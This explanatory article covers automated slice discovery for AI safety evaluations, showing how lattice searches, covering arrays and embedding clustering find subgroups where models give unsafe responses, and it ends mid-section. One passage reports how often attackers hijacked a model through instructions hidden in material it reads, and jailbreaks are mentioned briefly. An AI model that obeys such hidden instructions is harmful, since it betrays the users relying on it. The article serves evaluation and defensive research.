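# Finding the subgroups on which an AI safety evaluation fails: automated slice discovery and searches over crossed attributes

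## What is an error slice, and why can an average safety score hide one?

An error slice is a group of test examples on which a machine learning model fails more often than on the rest, and slice discovery is the automated search for such groups. Most of the methods come from image classification, where a model might recognise most cars but miss those photographed from the inside. They also apply to safety evaluations of language models, which measure how often a model gives harmful help. Developers usually report the result as one percentage, which can look good even when the model fails badly on one kind of request, such as requests about one type of harm in one language.

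### From prompts to a percentage

A typical safety evaluation sends a model prompts that ask for something it should decline or redirect. A human annotator or a judge model (a second language model with grading instructions) labels each response as safe or unsafe, and the score is the share of responses with one of those labels. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5 reports results on prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. For the model without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), the harmless response rate was 96.34%, with a margin of 0.16 points either way, so the unsafe rate was 3.66%. That one percentage covers 112 combinations of policy area and language.

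A comparison between subgroups can depend on the denominator of the failure rate. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, reports two rates. The attack success rate is the number of harmful responses divided by the number of all prompts, the same as the unsafe rate here. The harmful content rate divides the harmful responses by only the prompts that the model did not refuse. If a model refuses 80 of 100 prompts and answers 10 of the other 20 harmfully, the first rate is 10% and the second is 50%. The study also notes that a model can look safer in another language than in English because it barely understands that language.

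### Slices, cells and lift

Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* defines a slice as a set of data samples that share a characteristic, and uses "subgroup" to mean the same thing. An attribute is a recorded property of an example, such as a prompt's language, which might have the value Swahili. A cell is the slice of examples that share one combination of attribute values, such as all the Swahili prompts about privacy. A slice's support is the number of examples in it.

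An error slice is a slice on which the model fails clearly more often than on the remaining examples. The size of the difference is the lift, the failure rate inside the slice minus the failure rate outside it. With 12% failures inside and 3% outside, the lift is 9 percentage points. Some researchers compare the slice with the whole dataset instead. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), for example, requires the average loss in the slice (loss being a measure of how wrong the model is) to exceed the average loss over the whole population by a set threshold. The two comparisons differ by a simple factor:

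gap to the overall rate = lift × (1 − the slice's share of all examples)

The difference is negligible for a slice with 1% of the examples, but a slice with half of them raises the overall rate enough that the gap between the slice's rate and the overall rate is only half the lift.

Both works also require a slice to be coherent, meaning that a person can see what its examples have in common. Without that requirement, a search could simply return the set of all failed examples, which has a failure rate of 100% but doesn't help an engineer predict where the next failure will come from.

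### A grid of 100 cells

Suppose an evaluator tests a model in 10 languages on 10 harm categories, with 50 prompts for each combination of language and category, or 5,000 in all. In 99 of the combinations, the model gives one unsafe response, a rate of 2%. In the remaining one, Swahili prompts about privacy, it gives 20, a rate of 40%.

| Slice | Support | Unsafe responses | Unsafe rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
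| All prompts | 5,000 | 119 | 2.4% | none |
| Swahili, all categories | 500 | 29 | 5.8% | 3.8 points |
| Privacy, all languages | 500 | 29 | 5.8% | 3.8 points |
| Swahili and privacy | 50 | 20 | 40% | 38 points |

The bad cell raises the rate for any group of prompts that includes it. The increase equals the cell's share of the group times its lift, which is the difference between the rates inside and outside the cell. With a lift of 38 points, the cell adds 0.38 points to the overall rate because it makes up 1% of all prompts, and 3.8 points to the Swahili rate because it makes up 10% of the Swahili prompts.

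An attentive evaluator might notice one language at 5.8% when the other nine are at 2%, but in a real evaluation the other nine would vary, making the outlier harder to see. Even without that variation, the evaluator couldn't tell from the breakdowns how large the problem is. A model whose worst cell had an unsafe rate of about 9% would, on average, produce exactly the same totals by language and by category if the other Swahili cells and the other privacy cells were near 5.4% and everything else was near 1.6%. The 9% is what the two attributes predict if their effects add: the overall 2.4%, plus 3.4 points for Swahili, plus 3.4 points for privacy. The other 31 points of the 40% are the interaction, the part of a cell's failure rate that its separate attributes do not predict, and the evaluator can see it only by looking at the cell itself.

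A second model could spread 119 unsafe responses evenly over the grid. Its overall rate would still be 2.4%, but no group of users would get unsafe answers 40% of the time. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models' advice in industrial plants, makes this argument against ranking systems by one score. Two systems can have equal scores even if one is badly calibrated when its evidence is poor and the other often picks a less useful but still admissible action.

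Anthropic published a result similar to the grid for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a limited set of partners in 2026. The model's overall harmless response rate was 97.84%, and the rates by language ranged only from 97.53% in Chinese to 98.06% in Hindi. Yet in one harm category, illegal and controlled substances, it failed to respond appropriately more than 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The breakdown by language could not have revealed this, because a failure that is equally common in every language lowers all the figures together. A breakdown by category alone was enough, but Anthropic had only just added that category to its tests. On a harder, English-only set of prompts without that category, Mythos Preview scored 99.14%, level with Opus 4.6 at 99.19%.

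### Why a list of subgroups is not enough

The obvious remedy is to decide beforehand which subgroups matter and report a rate for each. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a study of automated moderation across languages, advises platforms to ask their vendors for error rates by language and dialect instead of averages. Fairness auditors have worked this way for years, as in Gender Shades, the 2018 audit that crossed gender with skin type to test commercial face-analysis systems. This approach takes little effort and often works. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports how often attackers could hijack the model Claude Haiku 5.5 by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 7.1% of the time overall, but the rate across three types of task ranged from 0.2% in coding to 24.4% when the model operates a computer through its graphical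 interface. The separate rates are enough to show that deploying the model only for coding carries a very different risk from deploying it to click through websites.

Such a list works only when the people who write it have thought of the right subgroup and have the resources to test it. The number of candidates multiplies with each added attribute. Adding three attributes to the grid, say five framings of the request, five user personas and four conversation lengths, turns the 100 cells into 10,000. Keeping 50 prompts in each cell would take 500,000 prompts, while the original 5,000 would leave an average of half a prompt per cell. Slices that fix only some of the five attributes are also candidates, which brings the total to 21,779. *HiBug2* (2025), which describes a slice discovery method for image models, names this combinatorial explosion as an obstacle even for software that enumerates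 the slices automatically.

Some properties that matter are not recorded. In a medical example from Stanford AI Lab, models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to rely on the chest drain, a device that doctors typically use to treat the condition. The models often miss a collapsed lung when the image shows no drain, and missing one of these cases could be life-threatening. Many X-ray datasets do not record which patients have a drain, so nobody can compute the failure rate for patients without one. Safety evaluations of language models have similar gaps. When Anthropic's policy experts read the transcripts of Claude Opus 5, they found that in several domains the failures clustered in requests presented as mockups, fiction or role-play. The published breakdown does not include this property, which is neither a policy area nor a language.

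The experts found the pattern by reading, which works when failures are few and the pattern is plain. But when Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues laid out all 155 images that a standard classifier got wrong when detecting cars, in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, they concluded that finding trends by eye was difficult and slow. Their algorithm then picked out several slices from the same model's results, including car interiors, racecars and police vehicles.

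The remaining weakness is that evaluators have to guess which groups to check. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) points out that it is often hard to know before testing which groups matter for a model's performance. The Mythos Preview result supports this. The developer had a long-standing test suite, but until it added a new category, the suite did not cover the subject on which its new model was weakest.

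### Three ways to search

A slice discovery method takes the examples and the model's results and returns candidate error slices, so the evaluator doesn't have to name them in advance. Some methods search combinations of recorded attributes and rank them by how badly the model does. Others, such as Domino, turn each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar examples close together, and look for regions where failures are concentrated. A third group uses a language model to read examples, describe what the failures might have in common, and test each description against the data.

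The boundaries between these families are loose. *HiBug2* first generates attributes for images and then searches their combinations. *GH-ESD* (2025), which sorts most earlier work into the first two families, adds explicit hypotheses with statistical checks. The choice of family limits what a search can find. For example, *VISLIX* (2025) criticizes a method that looks for failures among predefined visual concepts, such as "bus" and "car", because it cannot describe a slice for which it has no concept. Methods that cluster embeddings avoid this limit, but a person may be unable to interpret the clusters.

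### Two ways to go wrong

A search can miss real error slices. Recall is the share of real error slices that a method finds, so a method that finds four of the ten slices on which a model fails has a recall of 40%. In ordinary use nobody can calculate recall, because nobody knows all the real slices, so researchers create slices deliberately. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a classifier to detect neckties on celebrity photographs chosen so that neckties and eyeglasses usually appeared together. The model was right about 99.1% of the people without neckties, but only 51.9% of those who wore glasses. Because the researchers had created this slice, they could check whether a search found it.

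A search can also report a spurious slice, one whose high failure rate comes from chance or faulty measurement. Chance produces many spurious slices when a search covers many cells, a problem statisticians call multiple testing. If the true unsafe rate were 2% in every cell of the grid, about eight of the 100 cells would still show three or more unsafe responses out of 50, a rate of at least 6%.

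Faulty measurement is harder to spot, because collecting more data does not remove it. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a safety test for language models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, compares three widely used judge models. The judges agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 for one pair and 0.48 for another, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They flagged similar shares of responses overall (14%, 17% and 20%), but each was more sensitive to certain subcategories of harm. An evaluator who relied on one judge could therefore find an "error slice" in the subcategory where that judge is strictest, even if the tested model behaved no worse there than elsewhere.

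The same problem arises when two slices have different grading rules. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, tested without a system prompt, gave harmless responses to 98.80% of single prompts about suicide and self-harm, but behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 63% of longer conversations on the subject. The 63% is worrying in itself, but the 36-point gap is not a lift, because one bad turn fails a whole conversation, whereas each single-prompt result depends on just one reply.

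Evaluators usually guard against chance findings with a holdout set, examples they keep out of the search and use only to check its results. If a search flags Swahili and privacy, the evaluator runs 50 more prompts from that cell and counts the failures again. A true failure rate of 40% will show up again, but a high rate that arose by chance most likely will not. A holdout set doesn't help if the judge is faulty, because the judge will mislabel the new responses in the same way. Someone who reads Swahili then has to check the labels.

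## How do tools search combinations of known attributes?

When every example already has labels, such as language and harm category, a program can build every slice those labels allow. The slices form a hierarchy called a lattice, with the whole dataset at level 0. A level 1 slice fixes one attribute value, such as Swahili. A level 2 slice fixes two, such as Swahili and privacy, and lies inside the broader slices "Swahili" and "privacy", which are its parents.

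The number of slices grows quickly from one level of the lattice to the next. In the earlier example with five attributes and 21,779 slices, levels 1 to 5 have 34, 445, 2,800, 8,500 and 10,000 slices. Search tools differ mainly in how they score a slice and which parts of the lattice they skip.

A smaller lattice makes the differences visible. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 100 prompts for each combination of two languages, two harm categories and two framings, 800 in all, and counts the unsafe responses:

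| | Fraud, direct | Fraud, role-play | Privacy, direct | Privacy, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Swahili | 2 | 2 | 18 | 22 |

The overall unsafe rate is 52 out of 800, or 6.5%. The model's one problem is with Swahili prompts about privacy, where the rate is 20%, compared with 2% everywhere else. The lattice has 26 slices: six with one value, 12 with two and eight with three.

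### Slice Finder

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced Slice Finder, a tool for ordinary classifiers that works from the loss on each example. In a safety evaluation, the loss can simply be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The tool compares each slice with all the examples outside it and computes an effect size:

effect size = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

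With losses of 0 and 1, the difference in the numerator is the lift. The denominator expresses it in units of the typical spread of the losses, and by a common rule of thumb 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In their example, a model that predicts people's incomes had an average loss of 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, an effect size of 0.28. Slice Finder also runs Welch's t-test, which checks whether a difference is too large to put down to chance given the number of examples:

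t = (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside / examples inside + variance outside / examples outside)

The search goes down the lattice one level at a time. At each level, the tool keeps the slices whose effect size reaches a threshold T, sorts them with the largest first, and returns those that pass the t-test, which is corrected to limit false findings over many tests. It then adds one more attribute value to the slices that failed either check. The search ends when it has found k slices, where k is set by the user, or has no slices left to expand. It never expands a slice it has already returned, because any slice within it would be smaller and take more words to describe.

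This rule makes the result depend heavily on T. In the table of 800 prompts, "Swahili" and "privacy" each have a rate of 11% and an effect size of 0.37. With T at 0.4, a value that Chung and colleagues used in experiments, both effect sizes are too small, so the search continues to "Swahili and privacy", which has an effect size of 0.60. Slice Finder correctly returns only that slice. With T at 0.3, it returns "Swahili" and "privacy" at level 1 and never evaluates their combination, so the evaluator would miss the 20% rate where the two overlap.

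Slice Finder can also search by training a decision tree to separate the examples that the model gets wrong. A tree is easy to read, but its groups do not overlap, so it can return at most one of two overlapping error slices. When Chung and colleagues planted overlapping slices in synthetic data by flipping labels at random, the lattice search was consistently more accurate than the tree.

### SliceLine

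Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, objected that Slice Finder's rule against looking inside returned slices might hide the ones with the largest errors. They replaced the two thresholds with a single score that rewards a high error rate and penalises a small slice:

score = α × (slice's error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (number of all examples / support − 1)

The weight α sets how much the error rate counts compared with size. The whole dataset always scores 0, and SliceLine returns the K slices with the highest scores above 0. The paper's pseudocode lists a default α of 0.5, but no slice can score above 0 at that value or below. A slice's error rate can be at most (all examples / support) times the overall rate, which happens when the slice contains every error, and even then the size penalty cancels the reward at α = 0.5. Most of the paper's experiments used 0.95.

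SliceLine also requires a minimum support, by default 32 examples or 1% of the dataset, whichever is larger. Adding an attribute value never makes a slice larger, so if a slice is too small, SliceLine can prune every slice inside it. With 5,000 prompts spread evenly over the five-attribute lattice, the minimum is 50 examples. Only 579 of the 21,779 slices reach it, and none of those fixes four or five attributes.

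A slice can have a higher error rate than any of its parents, but it can never contain more errors than the parent with the fewest. SliceLine uses that parent's error count and the minimum support to calculate the highest score the slice could have. If this upper bound is at most 0, or at most the K-th best score so far, SliceLine skips the slice and every slice inside it without reading the data.

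*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes the procedure for errors recorded as 0 or 1, a form that also suits safety labels. For the table of 800 prompts, with α = 0.95, a minimum support of 32 and K = 3, the procedure runs as follows.

At level 1, every slice has 400 prompts. The rate for "Swahili" is 11%, or 1.69 times the overall rate, so its score is 0.95 × 0.69 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.61. "Privacy" has the same score. "Role-play" has a rate of 7% and scores 0.02, and the other three slices score below 0.

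At level 2, the bounds are too loose for SliceLine to skip any combinations. For example, "English" and "fraud" each contain eight unsafe responses, so their combination has at most eight. Its highest possible score is 1.50, which assumes that all eight fall in a slice of 32 prompts. SliceLine must therefore count all 12 combinations, each with 200 prompts. "Swahili and privacy" scores 1.82, while "Swahili and role-play" and "privacy and role-play" score 0.65 each. These three replace the list from level 1.

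At level 3, six of the eight combinations have a parent with only four unsafe responses. Even if all four fell in a slice of 32 prompts, the score would be −0.32, so SliceLine skips them. It evaluates the remaining two and returns this list:

| Slice | Support | Unsafe rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, privacy, role-play | 100 | 22% | 1.92 |
| Swahili, privacy | 200 | 20% | 1.82 |
| Swahili, privacy, direct | 100 | 18% | 1.33 |

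The search evaluated 20 of the 26 slices and is guaranteed to have found the three highest scores, whereas Slice Finder gives no such guarantee. The savings matter more on large datasets. SliceLine searched three levels in 5.6 seconds on census data with 32,561 people and 14 attributes. Sagadeeva and Boehm also ran it on 192 million online advertising records with about 76 million attribute values. Only 209 of those values met the minimum support, and the search covered six levels in under 45 minutes. Pruning worked less well when attributes were strongly correlated, because combinations of many attributes still contained many examples, and Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop after three or four levels. Safety evaluations rarely have more than a few thousand prompts, so the number of examples per slice limits the search long before computing time does.

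### DivExplorer

*Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) ranks slices by divergence, the error rate in the slice minus the error rate in the whole dataset. The slice "Swahili and privacy" has a divergence of 20% − 6.5% = 13.5 points, compared with a lift of 18 points.

Their tool, DivExplorer, uses frequent pattern mining, a family of algorithms first used to find products that shoppers often buy together. The algorithm lists every combination of attribute values that meets a minimum support, and the tool calculates the divergence of each. It returns all of these combinations, 26 in the table of 800 prompts, and lets the user sort them, so it doesn't need an upper bound on the score.

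The tool also calculates how much each attribute value contributes to a slice's divergence, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. It adds the slice's attribute values one at a time, records how much each addition changes the divergence, and averages these changes over all possible orders. For "Swahili, privacy, role-play", which has a divergence of 15.5 points, Swahili and privacy contribute about 7.2 points each and role-play only 1.2. An evaluator can conclude that the role-play framing hardly matters, even though it appears in the slice with the highest rate.

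### Why one problem appears several times

All three SliceLine results above come from the same problem, and the second slice is the first and third put together. The role-play version ranks first because it has four more unsafe responses per 100 prompts than the direct version. If the true rate were 20% for both framings, a difference of at least four would arise by chance about half the time.

This overlap follows from how the lattice is built. Slices inside an error slice tend to have the same high rate, and every slice that contains a large part of it has a raised rate. With a larger K, SliceLine would return 10 of the 26 slices, including "Swahili and direct" and "privacy and role-play", without finding a second problem. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) reports the same overlap in a test with document lookups, where five of the six confirmed patterns were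 versions of one difficulty, long chains of lookups. The paper's stricter checking procedure, JANUS, confirmed no error patterns in samples from two public benchmarks where SliceLine had found groups with high error rates.

Developers have tried several remedies. Slice Finder doesn't search inside a slice it has already returned, which removes narrower duplicates but can also hide the worst slice, as in the example with T at 0.3. *AutoSlicer* (2022) uses a similar rule and also skips anything inside a slice that was too small. The documentation of the DivExplorer software describes a gentler option, which drops a slice if its divergence barely differs from that of a broader one. With a limit of three points, this would remove every slice in the example that combines a framing with something else. "Swahili and privacy" would then be at the top, followed by "Swahili" and "privacy". *Divisi*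 (2025), an interactive tool that its developers tried out with 13 data practitioners, draws a map of how the slices overlap and lets the user decide.

### When the prompts do not exist yet

All these tools need results to search. An evaluator who hasn't written the prompts yet must first decide which combinations to test, and software testers have long used covering arrays for this. A t-way covering array is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for every set of t attributes at least once. When t is two, the array is called pairwise.

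For the two languages, two categories and two framings, four tests are enough for pairwise coverage:

| Test | Language | Category | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Fraud | Direct |
| 2 | English | Privacy | Role-play |
| 3 | Swahili | Fraud | Role-play |
| 4 | Swahili | Privacy | Direct |

Any two values of different attributes, such as Swahili and role-play, appear together in one of the four tests. Three-way coverage would require testing all eight combinations, because there are only three attributes.

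Pairwise coverage saves more tests as the number of attributes grows. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that writes safety prompts for all 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 combinations of 14 harm categories, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. The styles include slang, misspellings and role-play, and the techniques include appeals to evidence and to authority. Pairwise coverage takes at least 14 × 6 = 84 tests, because each test contains only one pairing of a category with a style. The paper suggests adding languages as another attribute. Ten languages would raise the full count to 4,200, but the pairwise minimum only to 14 × 10 = 140.

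ASTRAL offers pairwise selection as an option, but its experiments tested all 420 combinations with three prompts each, 1,260 in total. GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts, using examples that had previously drawn unsafe responses and, in one version, recent news from the web. The comparison set contained 1,260 prompts drawn at random from BeaverTails, a fixed public dataset, with 90 for each harm category. The experiments ran both sets on seven models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna.

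On five of the seven models, at least two of ASTRAL's three versions found more than twice as many unsafe responses as the fixed dataset. The best version found 31% more on Vicuna and 22% more on Llama 3, where another version found slightly fewer than the fixed dataset (56 compared with 59). These results show that the generated prompts were more effective, but don't show that covering the combinations was the reason. The fixed dataset was also balanced across categories, and ASTRAL's prompts had the further advantage of being modelled on earlier successes. None of the versions tested used the same generator without a coverage plan.

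The results are also old for this field, since the experiments took place around November 2024 and some of the models dated from 2023. GPT-3.5 served as the judge because it was the most accurate of the models tested for that role, at 93% on hand-labelled responses, but it still missed about 9% of the unsafe ones. Role-play was the most effective style on most of the models, though not on either Llama model, and the persuasion techniques made little difference. The ranking of styles could well be different on current models.

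### One test per pair cannot measure a rate

A covering array guarantees a test for each pair, but that test may not reveal a problem. In the four-test array above, only the last test combines Swahili with privacy. The model responds unsafely to that test 18% of the time, so the array would miss the problem 82% of the time. If the test did produce an unsafe response, the evaluator would know that the model can fail there but not how often. At 95% confidence, one failure in one test is consistent with any true rate from 2.5% to 100%. Twenty failures in 50 tests narrow the range to about 26% to 55%.

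Ugarte and colleagues used three prompts for each combination of category, style and persuasion technique, which gives 90 for each category and 210 for each style. They reported failures only for single attribute values, and their data would support few searches at level 2. There are 15 prompts for each pairing of category and style, 18 for category and technique, and 42 for style and technique. SliceLine's default minimum of 32 would therefore allow only the pairings of style and technique. An evaluator can thus use a covering array to look for signs of failure across many combinations, but needs many more prompts for the suspicious combinations before comparing their failure rates.

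### How the choice of attributes changes the guarantee

The same set of tests can meet or fail a coverage requirement depending on how the evaluator divides it into attributes. Wan and Wang (2026) demonstrated this in *M3-Test* with models that answer questions about photographs. They altered each image in five ways, such as blur, and each question in five ways, such as keyboard errors, each at four strengths. This gave 20 versions of each image, 20 of each question and 400 combinations.

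If "image version" and "question version" are two attributes with 20 values each, pairwise coverage requires all 400 combinations. Splitting each attribute into the type and strength of the alteration gives four attributes, and 25 tests suffice. But those 25 tests no longer pair every image version with every question version. They cover blur with keyboard errors, and blur at strength 3, but perhaps not blur at strength 3 with keyboard errors at strength 2. Similarly, an evaluator who merged ASTRAL's style and persuasion technique into one attribute with 30 values would need all 420 combinations for pairwise coverage.

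Because Wan and Wang ran all 400 combinations, they could check what a smaller suite would have missed. They looked at questions that a model had answered correctly with no alteration and with each of the 40 single alterations. Qwen2.5-VL failed 29% of these questions in at least one combination, and Qwen3-VL failed 26%, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed. The next table shows the share of these vulnerable questions that each way of choosing 25 tests would have found.

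| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays, average of 64 | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations on which other models had failed | 80% | 80% |

Pairwise arrays were better than random choice on average, but some did worse. On Qwen2.5-VL, the share of vulnerable questions found ranged from 41% to 61% across the 64 arrays, although all of them gave the same guarantee. Failures depended on particular combinations of all four attributes, which pairwise coverage is not guaranteed to include. Testing the strongest alterations was more effective, but among the questions that passed all 25 tests at maximum strength, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed in some other combination.

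The study did not concern safety, and only part of it applies to safety evaluations. Languages and harm categories have no natural order of strength, so an evaluator cannot simply start with the strongest. Results from other models are easier to reuse, particularly for a developer who runs the same grid on each new version. However, the study estimates that collecting those results from scratch would take at least 327,000 calls to the other models.

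### Coverage inside the model

Prompts with different labels may still test much the same thing, and counting attribute combinations cannot reveal this. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures coverage from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. It runs 100 harmful prompts through the model and uses principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many numbers by a few, to find 64 directions along which the activations vary most. It treats these directions as safety concepts and measures how strongly each new prompt activates them.

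Three of their six criteria concern single directions, such as the share of directions that at least one test activates, and the other three concern combinations. One of the combination criteria counts how many of the 2,016 possible pairs of directions are activated together by at least one prompt, which is similar to the coverage a pairwise covering array provides.

One experiment tested whether padding a test suite with useless prompts would raise its coverage. Adding harmless prompts to a suite from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, raised the average of the six new measures by only 0.76%, but raised older measures, which count the activity of individual neurons, by 21.56%. On another benchmark, adding successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) raised the new measures by 17.89% and the older ones by 12.89%. This suggests that the new measures better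 identify relevant tests, at least for the three models tested, each with about seven billion parameters.

The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. The directions also have no names, so an evaluator cannot tell from an uncovered pair what kind of prompt to write next. The measure's usefulness also depends on the settings. On the Qwen model, the basic SORRY-Bench suite already covered nearly every pair of directions, so the pairwise measure could not detect improvements from better tests.

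## How does clustering find slices that nobody labelled?

The tools in the previous section can only combine attributes that someone has recorded. Clustering treats each example's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) as a point in space and looks for groups of nearby points on which the model often fails. It needs no attribute labels, but it can only find slices whose examples have embeddings close together.

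### Why k-means finds topics

The best-known clustering algorithm is k-means. The evaluator chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the examples. It assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its examples, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

This procedure never uses the test results. On a set of harmful requests, the clusters would probably follow topics such as drugs, fraud and weapons. If the model fails mainly on role-play prompts, each topic cluster will contain a few of the failures and no cluster will stand out. *AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) points out that clustering only the model's outputs has the opposite fault of grouping unrelated inputs that happen to get the same output.

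*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding the loss to the embedding as one more number often fails to fix this, probably because the other numbers outweigh it. If an embedding has 768 numbers, each with a variance of 1, the squared distance between two unrelated prompts averages 1,536. If one response is safe and the other unsafe, recorded as 0 and 1, the difference adds only 1 to that.

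Rao and colleagues therefore give the model's predictions a weight, α. They scale the text embedding and the predictions to the same length, multiply the predictions by α, and join the two lists, so both parts count equally when α is 1. They then link each example to its nearest neighbours and divide the network into densely connected groups. They used the groups to decide where a text classifier needed extra training data, which raised the worst subgroup's score on five datasets by 0.3 to 1.5 points over the best alternative. This gain came from the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how closely the groups matched the real subgroups.

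### Domino

Domino, which earlier found the car interiors and racecars, builds the results into the clustering itself. It works in three steps.

Domino first embeds the images with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP gives an image and a matching text similar embeddings, so Domino can later compare a cluster of images with a phrase.

Next, Domino fits a mixture model, which assumes that each example belongs to one of several hidden slices. Each slice has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a mix of correct labels and a mix of model predictions. The fitting procedure looks for the slices that make the observed data most likely, by maximising this sum over all examples:

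log-likelihood = Σ log [ Σ over slices of P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(label | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ ]

Clustering finds unlabelled slices by alternately calculating how likely each example is to belong to each slice and each slice's characteristics, given its likely members.

The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. Suppose a model responds unsafely to a prompt whose embedding fits cluster B five times as well as cluster A. The clusters are equally large, but 80% of the responses in A are unsafe, compared with 10% in B. The correct label has no effect, because it is "safe" for every prompt. The probability that the prompt belongs to A is 1/6, or 17%, when γ is 0, and 0.8 / (0.8 + 5 × 0.1), or 62%, when γ is 1. It is practically 100% when γ is 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used in their experiments. They advise users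 to lower γ when the slices seem incoherent and raise it when the slices contain too few errors.

Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those where the predictions differ most from the labels. A high γ makes the error rates in these clusters misleading, because an example's membership depends partly on whether the model got it wrong. In the earlier grid of 100 cells, 20 of the 50 Swahili prompts about privacy drew unsafe responses. Domino could put those 20 in one cluster and the 30 safe ones in another, so the first cluster would have an unsafe rate of 100%, compared with 40% for all 50 prompts. An evaluator should use the cluster only to identify what kind of prompt draws unsafe responses, and then measure the rate on all prompts of that kind.

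The last step is to describe each cluster in words. Domino averages the embeddings of the cluster's members, subtracts the average embedding of the most common class among them, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. Without the subtraction, the best match for a cluster of car interiors would probably be just "car". The phrases come from a list prepared in advance. For ordinary photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues made one phrase from each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. Domino can therefore find a cluster but fail to name it, for example if the right description combines a language with a type of harm and the list contains only single words.

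### What counts as similar

Other methods differ from Domino mainly in when they treat two examples as similar. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) introduced GEORGE, which clusters the tested classifier's activations from the layer just before its output. They argue that these activations must contain some trace of an error slice. The classifier's prediction depends only on the activations, so if two groups within a class had the same activations, it would have the same error rate on both. If one group has a higher error rate, the two groups' activations must be at least partly separate, and a larger difference in error rates requires more separation.

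A clustering algorithm can still miss the difference. Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and the small clusters were often the rare groups with the most errors. GEORGE therefore divides the data more finely to find small clusters and filters out the spurious ones. It also clusters each class separately, so it can't return a slice that spans two classes. In a safety test that mixes harmful and harmless requests, for example, GEORGE would search for unsafe answers and needless refusals separately.

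d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, usually take the same activations but look only for regions with a high loss, without dividing up the rest. A spotlight has a centre and a width, and each example gets a weight that falls with its distance from the centre:

weight = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

The method looks for the centre and τ that give the highest weighted average loss while keeping the total weight at or above a set minimum. The spotlight starts by covering the whole dataset and gradually shrinks. After finding one region, the method reduces the losses of the examples there and searches again.

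On a classifier that predicted gender from photographs of faces, five spotlights picked out faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor lighting, and Asian faces. d'Eon and colleagues got less clear results on chest X-rays and on a question-answering dataset. They also compared the spotlights with the individual examples that had the highest loss. In a set of Amazon reviews, the highest-loss examples were almost all labelling errors, such as a four- or five-star review that called a CD a waste of money. A safety evaluator who reads only the worst-scoring responses could similarly end up with a list of the judge model's mistakes.

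A minimum spotlight size can hide the high failure rate of a small slice. d'Eon and colleagues settled on a minimum of 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data, because the examples in smaller spotlights had no visible theme. In the grid of 5,000 prompts, 5% is 250 prompts, five times the size of a cell. A spotlight that covered all 50 Swahili prompts about privacy would therefore need 200 others. If the model failed on 2% of those others, the failure rate in the spotlight would be under 10%, compared with 40% in the Swahili privacy cell alone.

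*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* also requires a slice to be compact. It measures compactness along a manifold, which is a surface, often curved, on which the data lie. A long, bent group of examples can therefore count as compact even if its ends are far apart in a straight line. PlaneSpot, a simple method from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), represents the images in only two dimensions. This makes them easy to plot and inspect, but groups that are separate in the full embedding may overlap.

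Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, want each slice to contain examples that the model gets "wrong for the same reason". They define the reason in terms of the training data, using influence functions. These estimate how much the loss on a test example would change if the developer removed one training example and retrained the model. Their method, InfEmbed, gives each example a short list of numbers, so that the dot product of a test example's list and a training example's list yields this influence. It then forms slices by running k-means on the test examples' lists.

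If the calculation uses only the model's last layer, the similarity of two examples is:

similarity = (error in A · error in B) × (activations of A · activations of B)

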